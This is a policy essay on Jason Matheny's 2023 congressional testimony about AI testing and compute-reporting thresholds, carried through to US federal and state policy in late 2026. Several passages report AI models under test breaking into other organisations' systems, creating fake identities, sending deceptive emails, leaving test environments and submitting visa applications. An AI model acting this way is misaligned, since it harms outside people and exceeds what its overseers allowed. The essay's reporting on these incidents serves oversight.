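# Jason Matheny's June 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee on AI risks

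## The hearing and what Matheny told it

On 22 June 2023 the US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee heard five witnesses on artificial intelligence (AI). The first was Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has worked on American security and domestic policy for 75 years. In the two pages of *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) recommended five federal actions to make AI trustworthy, ranging from research on chips to compulsory reports on the largest AI projects. He also argued that safety would help American AI companies keep their lead in the market.

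The hearing came less than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of general debate. Chairman Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted to know how Congress could support AI innovation that served the national interest. According to the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he asked for "proper safeguards without overregulation" and expressed concern about China, citing a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese. Zoe Lofgren of California, the Ranking Member (the senior member of the minority party), thought regulation might be necessary. She listed the risks of misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity, as well as the "existential risks" that some people had suggested. Both noted that the committee had written the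 National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law on research, workforce and technical standards, which were the committee's usual subjects.

Four other witnesses followed Matheny. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, asked for publicly funded computing so that start-ups would depend less on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, defended open publication of both. Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, wanted independent researchers to have access to companies' models and legal protection when they look for flaws. Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, pressed for wider education in AI and constant checks on whether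 policies work.

Matheny had been CSET's founding director. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* that he supplied to Congress, he had also directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and had led White House policy on technology and national security before he took over RAND in July 2022. Earlier, he worked for the Center for Biosecurity. His proposals for research programmes, contract terms and security requirements reflect this background in government research and national security. His listed employers include no AI company.

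According to a footnote in the written statement, its opinions are Matheny's alone and should not be read as the views of RAND or its sponsors. Another note states that testimony is not a RAND research publication, though RAND's witnesses routinely draw on its research. The five recommendations are therefore one well-placed expert's advice, not backed by RAND's review process for research.

### The five recommendations

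Several of them depend on how companies build AI. A modern system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training. During training, the program processes very large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers whose count gives a rough measure of its size. The stored values of those parameters are the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training a large model takes a computing cluster, which is many AI chips linked together. Engineers measure the computing involved by the total number of arithmetic steps, called operations.

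Matheny gave his recommendations in this order:

1. Fund "moonshots", ambitious research projects, on general methods for judging an AI system's safety before release, on agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) that keep to a set of values in all situations, and on controls inside AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without safeguards.
2. Hold prize competitions for research on AI safety and security, because prizes pay only for results and spare small businesses the cost of writing applications.
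3. Ensure that American developers assess the risks of a model before they train it and test it before they deploy it, including by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm.
4. Give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes US technical standards, the resources to go on applying its voluntary framework for managing AI risk and to take full part in international standards work.
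5. Require companies to report very large clusters, training runs and models, and use federal contracts to impose security against model theft and "know your customer" screening, the identity check that banks already make, on the firms that rent out computing or develop AI.

The research, prizes and NIST funding on Matheny's list would cost the government money but bind nobody, and they fit easily within a science committee's business. Testing and reporting would put duties on private companies. For testing, Matheny wrote "ensure", which leaves open whether Congress should legislate or rely on contracts. For reporting, he wrote "require". In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record of his spoken testimony, he limited the risk assessments to "very large models". The written text has no such limit, so only the written version of the third recommendation would cover a university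 group training a small model.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was chairing by then, objected to the word "trustworthy" in the title of Matheny's testimony because it credits software with a human quality, and he asked what it meant. Matheny gave an engineer's definition. People trust a seatbelt or an antilock brake when it behaves as predicted and stays safe and reliable across a range of conditions, he said, and he wanted the same of AI. Obernolte agreed that such properties can be measured but still thought the word misleading. Matheny's definition suits testing, but it fits less well with the moonshot on agents that "persistently follow a set of values", because Obernolte's complaint was that nobody had explained what it would mean for software to have values.

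### The dangers he named

Matheny's written statement was about risk but gave little detail on what might go wrong. He mentioned "security and safety vulnerabilities", a major accident that could end the United States' lead, and "intentional or accidental misuse", but gave no examples of any of them. In his oral testimony, he said a misuse could also end that lead, and again did not elaborate.

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could keep basic AI research open without exposing itself to security threats. Matheny urged caution with the largest foundation models, which are general-purpose models with many uses, including some their makers did not foresee. He said researchers were only beginning to learn how such models could help someone develop cyber weapons or biological weapons or mount massive disinformation attacks. He wanted the largest models red-teamed before publication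 because developers cannot take them back once they are released. Delangue objected a few minutes later that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China.

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked whether existing cybersecurity standards could cope with attacks that use AI. "We're not equipped yet," Matheny said. He said language models make targeted phishing easier because they write fluent, personal messages without the misspellings that give many fraudulent emails away. They also write computer code, and he thought future models might produce capable cyber weapons at a scale beyond even state programmes. The same tools can strengthen defence, so he called for research that would give defenders a lasting advantage. Murdick agreed, and expected cybersecurity to be among the first fields to show AI's effects.

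When Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, raised the threat to Taiwan, Matheny said that the United States depended on the island for 90 per cent of its most advanced microelectronics and that an invasion would be an economic catastrophe. He proposed helping Taiwan defend itself. He did not mention export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced technology to other countries, and they do not appear in either of his opening statements. Murdick did, telling Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, that the United States could make them work only together with its allies. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he also asked whether anyone knew if the chip controls already in force had slowed the rival they were aimed at.

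### What he had told other committees

Matheny had been much more explicit earlier in the year. His February statement to the House Intelligence Committee, which RAND (2023) published, dealt with synthetic biology and AI together. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) was his March testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) was his April testimony to a subcommittee of Senate Armed Services.

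| Date in 2023 | Committee | Dangers of AI named | Measures on AI chips and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | House Intelligence | Cyber weapons; disinformation | None |
| 8 March | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Cyber weapons; disinformation; biological weapons; military AI in China and Russia | Consider tracking where high-performance hardware goes and what it does |
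| 19 April | Senate Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Automated development of cyber weapons; military AI in China and Russia | Strong export controls; chips that allow remote throttling; on-chip controls; reports on large clusters |
| 22 June | House Science, Space, and Technology | Accidents; misuse | On-chip controls; reports on large clusters |

The reporting rule, customer screening, protection against theft and chip controls, which made up much of the June list, were already in the April one, but Matheny gave a different reason for them in June. In March and April he wrote that the United States led the world in AI but might lose that position to China, which aimed to be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the June statement he repeated the opening clause about American leadership but wrote that an accident at home could end it, and he did not mention China. The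 reporting rule, which in April was meant to keep "bad actors" away from advanced systems, was now meant to guard against intentional or accidental misuse.

The most likely explanation is the audience. Matheny told the House committee that his five actions were within its jurisdiction, and a committee that oversees research and standards has little say over trade restrictions or defence procurement. Nothing in his answers suggests he had changed his mind about the dangers, since he named the same three to Babin that he had named to the Senate in March. But a reader who has only the June statement will underestimate how much national security drove the proposals.

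Matheny also changed which technology he linked to biological weapons between the statements. In February he linked the worst case, engineered viruses that could kill "many millions of people", to synthetic biology, and linked AI only to cyber weapons and disinformation. Eight days later he listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the applications of AI, and asked for more spending on biodefence because AI might help design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

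### Present harms against future ones

Chowdhury put more emphasis on present harms. When McCormick, half joking, cited the *Terminator* films and asked what guardrails would keep people safe from systems that could outthink them, she answered that such scenarios were "very, very far" off and that faulty models were already hurting people. Some had lost medical care or insurance because of a badly specified model, and an algorithm had wrongly kept people of colour off the waiting list for kidney transplants. She said these failures should come first because nobody yet knew how to fix them. Chowdhury (2023) had made a similar point, "Reality is not a movie", in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing of the House of Representatives*.

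Neither side offered much evidence. Chowdhury named no study, hospital or insurer, and her written testimony doesn't mention the transplant case. She also gave no basis for her estimate of how distant the film scenarios were. A better documented example had come up in March, when Matheny shared a panel with Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Givens described an automated system in Michigan that wrongly classed up to 40,000 applications for unemployment insurance as fraudulent. The state garnished people's wages and drove some of them into bankruptcy, and it later paid millions of dollars to the victims. That is strong evidence for Chowdhury's claim that badly designed automated systems do serious damage now, though it has no bearing on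 whether worse damage is coming.

Matheny's case was a forecast. The footnotes to his March, April and June statements support what he wrote about American leadership, and those from March and April also support what he wrote about China's plans and military AI. None supports his claims about cyber or biological weapons. At the March hearing, he explained that programmers were already writing a growing share of new software with the help of language models, and that if this continued, many more people might become able to mount cyber attacks that only states could mount then. He admitted that he did not know whether defence would keep pace. His argument extrapolated from a visible trend, which was reasonable for 2023. He gave the committees no comparable account of how a model would help with biological weapons.

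The two witnesses contradicted each other less than the exchange suggests. Chowdhury was answering McCormick about machines that turn on people, whereas Matheny's examples all involved people misusing machines, and he did not take up Lofgren's mention of existential risk. Both wanted more red teaming, but they disagreed over which systems deserve attention first. An algorithm that ranks transplant patients can be tiny, so Matheny's reporting rule, which applies only above a certain amount of computing, would not cover it. Chowdhury's outside auditors could catch it, but they would be less useful in the case Matheny put to Babin if they first saw a dangerous model after its developer had published the weights.

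## Testing AI before release, and the claim that safety helps industry

Matheny's case for federal testing was commercial. He wrote that the United States leads in AI, but that a major accident at home "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. He argued, without citing sources, that government standards and testing had made early aviation, cars and medicines safer, that safer products had won consumers' trust, and that this trust had made American companies market leaders. He thought government could do the same for AI. Many AI companies were asking for oversight, which he took as a sign that they thought it was good for business.

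### The history he appealed to

The nuclear comparison is shaky. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Growth in electricity demand had already slowed, and construction costs had climbed. Matheny wrote only that accidents set back "acceptance", which is easier to defend, since opposition hardened after the accident and regulators added requirements that delayed plants under construction. But a federal agency had licensed the reactor that failed, along with every other commercial reactor in the country, and this oversight did not protect the industry's reputation after the accident.

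The history of the car industry does not support the claim that safety helps industry. Congress passed the first comprehensive federal law on car safety in 1966, half a century after Ford and its rivals had made the United States the world's largest car producer. By 1980, Japan was making more vehicles than the United States. Matheny mentioned cars in his written statement but not in his spoken testimony.

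Aviation and medicines fit Matheny's claim better. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal certification of aircraft and pilots, with the industry's support, and American airliners came to dominate the world market over the next two decades. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. American drug companies became world leaders in the following decade. The timing supports Matheny in both cases, but the Second World War could also explain these successes. The US government paid for huge aircraft factories and for the mass production of penicillin, and the war ruined many foreign competitors.

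Chowdhury, another witness, had helped Fortune 500 companies adopt AI. She said in the committee's record that when they decided against a system, 99 per cent of the time it was because they could not trust or predict what it would do. The figure is surely not literal, but she was describing the same link between trust and sales that Matheny relied on, among corporate buyers rather than consumers. Murdick, also a witness, described the opposite effect. He said that after American rules stopped satellite makers from dealing with China, the US market shrank, and Japanese and European companies gained share with satellites free of American export restrictions. Those were trade rules, so the example is weak evidence about safety tests, but it does show that a badly chosen rule can drive customers away from a leading industry.

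### The American lead since 2023

By 2026 AI accidents were common, though none had been on the scale Matheny feared. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) listed cases in which AI agents had leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code and disrupted commercial platforms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, Delangue's company. The United States still leads, with Chinese models close behind. Smaller accidents have not ended that lead, and the claim remains untested for a major one.

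Buyers have not waited for trust either. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The survey left out companies that had avoided AI, whose distrust would matter most to Matheny's argument.

Jackson makes a more careful version of the argument in a paper published by RAND. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that reaches advanced AI second but manages the risks better could overtake the leader in the long run. This argument depends on accidents being frequent and damaging, not on consumers' feelings or a single disaster. Jackson supports the claim about accidents with hypothetical scenarios and older research on failures in complex systems, so the size of the effect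 is unknown.

President Trump has taken the opposite view of what endangers the lead. On 21 May 2026 he dropped a draft order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

Whether safety is "good for business" depends on the company. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers fear that federal safety reviews will steer customers towards "government-approved" models from the largest companies. If they are right, the largest companies could gain from oversight even if the industry as a whole did not, so their support for it is weak evidence for Matheny's claim.

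### What developers would test, and when

The first of Matheny's two checks, the risk assessment, takes place before the model is built. An assessor can therefore consider only how much computing power and what data the developer plans to use, what the previous model could do, and how well the company can guard the new one. Stopping at this stage also avoids the cost of training, which Farshchi told the committee was already more than $100 million for the most advanced models. The second check is a test of the finished model. Matheny did not say who should run it, what would count as a pass, or who could block a release.

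Matheny told Obernolte that trustworthy AI is safe, reliable and robust, but this definition doesn't include a way to test for those qualities. He came closest to describing a test when Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat and a doctor, raised the problem of false alarms from AI that reads mammograms. He proposed trials that compare the AI with current practice on precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). This works for a tool with one job, but a general-purpose model has thousands, and most of them have no established practice to compare it with.

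Farshchi thought formal tests could come too early. He said aviation became one of the safest forms of transport because aircraft had to meet set guidelines, but engineers still did not know all the ways a self-driving car can fail. He said such cars were perhaps 98 per cent safe and needed to be 99.999 per cent safe. Once the technology matured, an auditor could require a car to have accidents no more often than human drivers cause them, for example once every 100,000 miles. His caution applies even more to language models, which were newer and had no equivalent of miles driven. But red teaming can begin before a standard is finished, because it is a way of finding out how a system fails.

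The break-ins of 2026 exposed a gap in Matheny's timetable, because they happened during testing, before any rule tied to release would apply. His proposed assessment before training could help if it also covers how the developer will contain the model during tests.

### Regulating uses or models

Chairman Lucas asked whether the government should regulate specific uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation can by setting standards for self-driving cars, or restrict AI development more broadly. Delangue favoured regulating uses. He said AI resembles software, and that it makes sense to regulate what people do with software in risky fields rather than the technology itself. Matheny answered that the government might not be able to list the uses of a large foundation model beforehand, and that it was therefore essential to test and red-team the model itself.

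Delangue's approach can rely on existing agencies that have the relevant expertise and legal powers. Banks, hospitals and carmakers each have a regulator that can ask whether an AI system is fit for the job. But the approach works poorly for misuse. Matheny was right that someone who uses a general model to write a cyber weapon does not apply to any agency first, and that the model is already in circulation by the time the use is known.

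His answer creates a difficulty, because testers who can't list a model's uses in advance can't list all the tests it needs either. Red teamers can look for the dangers they have thought of, such as help with hacking, but a clean result shows only that they did not find those. This is why the first of his research "moonshots" was a general method of evaluation that would not need a separate test for each use. Without such a method, testing can catch some foreseeable dangers but cannot certify a model as safe.

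### A condition in the cloud contract

Matheny's written statement proposed using federal contracts to require customer screening and protection against theft. In his answers to members, he extended the idea to testing. He told Lucas that contracts with computing providers might be "one of the highest leverage points of governance". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later asked about requiring every federal contractor to go through NIST's risk framework. Matheny wanted the requirement to cover the contractors' customers as well.

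Suppose a federal agency rents servers from a large cloud company, and their contract says that anyone who trains a very large model on the company's machines must test it. A start-up that sells nothing to the government rents several thousand of the company's chips for three months. It has to produce a risk assessment before training and show the results of its safety evaluation and red teaming before release. If it refuses, the cloud company must turn it away or risk losing the federal contract. The start-up has to test its model even though Congress has passed no law on AI testing and no official has dealt with the start-up.

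Conditions in a few federal contracts could cover a large part of the industry. Lofgren observed that basically three companies had enough computing power for the largest language models, and Farshchi named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the dominant providers. All three sell cloud services to the government. The conditions would not cover a developer that owns its chips and has no federal contract, or one that rents computing power abroad.

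Matheny's model was the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in research, chiefly through ethics review and informed consent. He described it as binding any organisation that works with a federal contractor, even one without a federal contract of its own. The comparison is looser than he suggested, because the Common Rule applies to research that the government conducts or supports, and a partner in a funded study has to comply for that study. Matheny's condition would be tied to the equipment, so it would reach much further and cover private projects that have nothing to do with the government. A cloud company or its customers might well challenge it.

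The cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest as enforcers. Farshchi complained that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investor's computing services. Under Matheny's scheme, the same companies would collect safety assessments from start-ups, with a reason to be strict with competitors and lenient with firms they part own. Sending the results to NIST or an independent auditor would reduce that problem, but Matheny did not discuss this option.

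### Open release

Testing before release matters most for open models because, as Matheny had reminded Babin, nobody can recall them. Delangue objected that secrecy slows the United States more than China. In his opening statement, he had said that most recent progress in AI rested on published research, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He also argued that openness let universities and civil society check the work of big companies. His company's platform held more than 200,000 open models, with 5,000 added in the previous week. He wanted models released with safeguards, including documentation, staged release and moderation. Lieu, who said he generally favoured open source, asked how America could stay ahead if competitors could copy its models. Delangue answered that America was ahead because of openness, and that its lead had shrunk as companies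 became more secretive.

Delangue gave no measure of that effect, and his best examples were research papers, whereas Matheny wanted to hold back only the largest models until someone had tested them. Nearly all of the 200,000 models on Delangue's platform would have been too small to need that testing. A few weeks of testing would also be much less restrictive than secrecy. Chowdhury's experience at Twitter suggests that outsiders would be useful as testers. When her team opened one of its models to public scrutiny, people discovered that a single dot on a photograph could change how the algorithm cropped it, which her specialists had missed.

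Events since then have partly supported Delangue. According to Nolan, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of models that come close to the best American ones. Openness has therefore not kept them from catching up. Their success is also a problem for Matheny's proposal, because an American rule on testing before release would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its models.

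### Research, prizes and NIST

The second moonshot, agents that keep to their values in all situations, remains out of reach. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which, Nolan reports, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, so ordinary users would not have seen the same behaviour. But "all situations" includes these test conditions, and the institute's researchers do not fully understand why the models left the intended test environment for real targets.

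Matheny hoped that prizes would speed up such research. Prizes work well when a judge can recognise a solution, such as the discovery of a hidden flaw in a model. They work less well for developing agents that keep to their values, because no agreed test can show that an agent will do so in every situation. Competitors must also pay for their own computing, which could disadvantage the small businesses he wanted to attract.

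The common standards were to come from NIST, through its risk framework and its work on SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. Lieu liked the framework because it was general enough for any company to adopt, but for the same reason it does not define what counts as a dangerous result. NIST moved closer to testing in November 2023, when the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within it. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI has since announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

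### Testing in December 2026

No federal rule requires AI developers to test a model before releasing it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required the largest developers to share test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the laws that bind developers now come from the states. Two federal measures from 2026 address testing, but both are voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) on 29 September.

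| Matheny's proposal | Nearest federal measure | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | Accord: internal controls during training | Voluntary |
| Evaluation and red teaming before deployment | EO 14409: government access before release; Accord: internal controls and outside audit | Voluntary |
| Testing as a condition of cloud contracts | None in EO 14409 or the Accord | None |
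| Testing before open release of the largest models | None; EO 14409's framework reportedly leaves out open models | None |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires federal agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework under which developers can offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyber operations. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons, which Matheny had also named as a risk. Officials must consult NIST on the framework but need not consult it on which models qualify. Under another clause, the order must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

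The administration presented the framework to companies on 4 August and did not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers only closed models, and that officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. The government would therefore see a model only after its developer had made the expensive decisions, and would not see open models, the kind that most worried Matheny. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to release the text. Secrecy is a particular weakness by Matheny's reasoning, since a test can hardly increase consumers' trust if they do not know its scope and standards.

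The Accord covers more dangers and applies earlier in a model's development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team is to check those controls, an outside auditor is to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the results. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

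It had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will set its own minimum standards, so two auditors could approve quite different levels of safety.

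Trump's AI task force has taken a harder tone. In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately, and its leaders warned that delay "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. It has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

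## Reporting large computing clusters, training runs and models

The fifth recommendation contains the only numbers in Matheny's plan. Matheny wrote that companies should report "the development or distribution" of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and he gave an example of what "large" might mean for each: more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^26 operations for a training run and more than 100 billion parameters for a model. These are separate triggers. A company that passes one of them has something to report even if it is nowhere near the other two. Matheny did not argue for any of the figures. (Some copies of the statement lose the superscript and print the second figure as "1026", a total that a phone passes in less than a millionth of a second.)

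Matheny mentioned only the 10^26 figure in his spoken testimony, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record. The difference is large because that threshold is by far the hardest of the three to reach. He did not specify in either version who would receive the reports, what they would contain or when they would be due. Both versions apply to companies, so a university or government laboratory with a huge cluster would not have to report it.

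### Why count computing at all

Before a model exists to be tested, its developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take. Researchers had shown by 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and therefore computing. Large amounts of computing are also expensive and need thousands of chips in one place, which makes them fairly hard to hide and keeps students and small firms out of the rule. However, the amount of computing doesn't show what a model learned, since a model trained on virus genomes can use the same number of operations as one trained on poetry.

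At the hearing, Lofgren said that licensing means giving permission, whereas registration would only let the government oversee developers and prevent harm. She feared that Congress did not know enough to design a licensing system for such a fast-moving technology, and found registration less daunting. Chowdhury worried that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that the number of people a product affects might be a better trigger. Murdick thought licensing would mean new powers for existing agencies and perhaps a new agency.

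Matheny did not join that exchange, but his reporting rule counts as registration under Lofgren's distinction, because a company would tell the government about a training run and carry on with it. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article, nevertheless lists licensing among the policies he had recommended to the House Science Committee. Neither his written statement nor anything he said at the hearing supports this, though he also sent the committee written answers afterwards.

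### What the three numbers amount to

Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads) and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A common recipe, which comes from research at DeepMind in 2022, uses 20 tokens per parameter. For a model that just reaches Matheny's third trigger, this gives:

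6 × 10^11 parameters × (2 × 10^12) tokens = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-eightieth of Matheny's reporting threshold for training runs. A model trained the same way would need around 900 billion parameters to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would therefore perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and take about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. It could train the 100-billion-parameter model in 35 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 35-day run would cost about $1.7 million and the eight-year run about $140 million.

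The cluster and model triggers apply to projects of similar size, while the trigger for training runs applies to much larger ones. A developer who wanted to pass 10^26 operations in three months would need about 32,000 H100s. In 2023, only a few companies could have assembled that many, but well-funded start-ups, carmakers, trading firms and every large cloud company could have assembled a thousand.

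The table applies the formula where developers published a model's size and the amount of training data. For other models, it uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing.

| Model | Parameters | Operations in training | Over 100 billion parameters? | Over 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 4 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Llama 2, largest version (2023) | 70 billion | 8 × 10^23 | No | No |
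| GPT-4 (2023) | Not published | About 2 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | No |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Not published | About 5 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | Not published | 3–5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly | Yes |

No known model from 2023 exceeded 10^26. Under the version of the rule that Matheny read aloud, companies would therefore have reported no finished models that year, but they would have had to report the next generation while still planning it, which may have been the intention.

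The parameter trigger, the easiest of the three to check and the least informative, has the opposite fault. It would have required a report on BLOOM but not on Llama 2, which was smaller and clearly better. BLOOM is an open model that researchers trained on only 384 chips, and Delangue offered it to the committee as an example of openness making AI safer. The parameter count is also harder to interpret for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The table's figure for operations reflects that.

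### From the executive order to its revocation

Four months after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 used Matheny's figure of 10^26 operations as the reporting threshold for training runs, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second at a single site, which takes about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times Matheny's number. Such a cluster can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the order's thresholds for clusters and training runs match, unlike Matheny's. The order kept parameter counts only in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters.

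Measuring capacity was an improvement on counting chips, since 1,000 chips can do more computing with each new generation of hardware. But the order did not specify the precision of the operations, and chips work faster with less precise numbers. The Colossus cluster, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, had 100,000 H100s, which put it just under the order's threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and well over it in 8-bit.

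The order also required developers to describe their training plans, say who owned the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red teaming. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these demands regular and permanent. Companies would report every quarter whether they had passed a threshold or planned to within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, but never finalized it. Rescinding Biden's order was one of the first things Trump did on returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported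 targeting of standards agency*). Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models that outside estimates put clearly above 10^26 operations.

### The thresholds in force now

Computing thresholds outlived the order in state and European law.

| Rule | Training runs | Clusters | Main duty above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's proposal | 10^26 | 1,000 chips | Report | Not adopted in this form |
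| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | 10^20 operations a second | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | None | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

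California puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's amended act follows it closely. Neither state requires companies to report computing clusters or to announce large training runs in advance. The EU doesn't require cluster reports either, but a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. This is the closest remaining rule to Matheny's reporting rule, with a threshold a tenth of his. The EU treats the figure as a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

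It is uncertain how many models have now been trained with more than 10^26 operations, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computing they use for training and California's law does not require them to. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would have passed that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Ten is probably too low now. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can train one such model a month, and several companies have far more computing than that.

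The federal government has abandoned computing power as a trigger. Trump's June 2026 order relies instead on a classified cyber benchmark, which measures something much closer to the danger but can only be used once there is a model to test. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as largely extending existing industry practice to more federal agencies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, agrees with Thierer that the result is de facto licensing.

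The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes this as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Opponents of Biden's order had attacked its reporting rule as government overreach. Its replacement is closer to the permission system Lofgren had warned against, and companies can't look up the threshold.

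### Objections to counting operations

The most damaging objection is that a fixed threshold would miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate held from the hearing to December 2026, performance that took 10^26 operations in June 2023 would take about 2.6 × 10^24 by the end of that period, close to the number for Matheny's 100-billion-parameter model.

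The rate may not apply to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that most of the historical gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. If so, small developers are further behind than one would estimate from the average rate. Governments can also revise their thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027. But each reduction extends the rule to more developers, including some whose models are years behind the best, so the rule gradually loses the narrow scope that made it acceptable.

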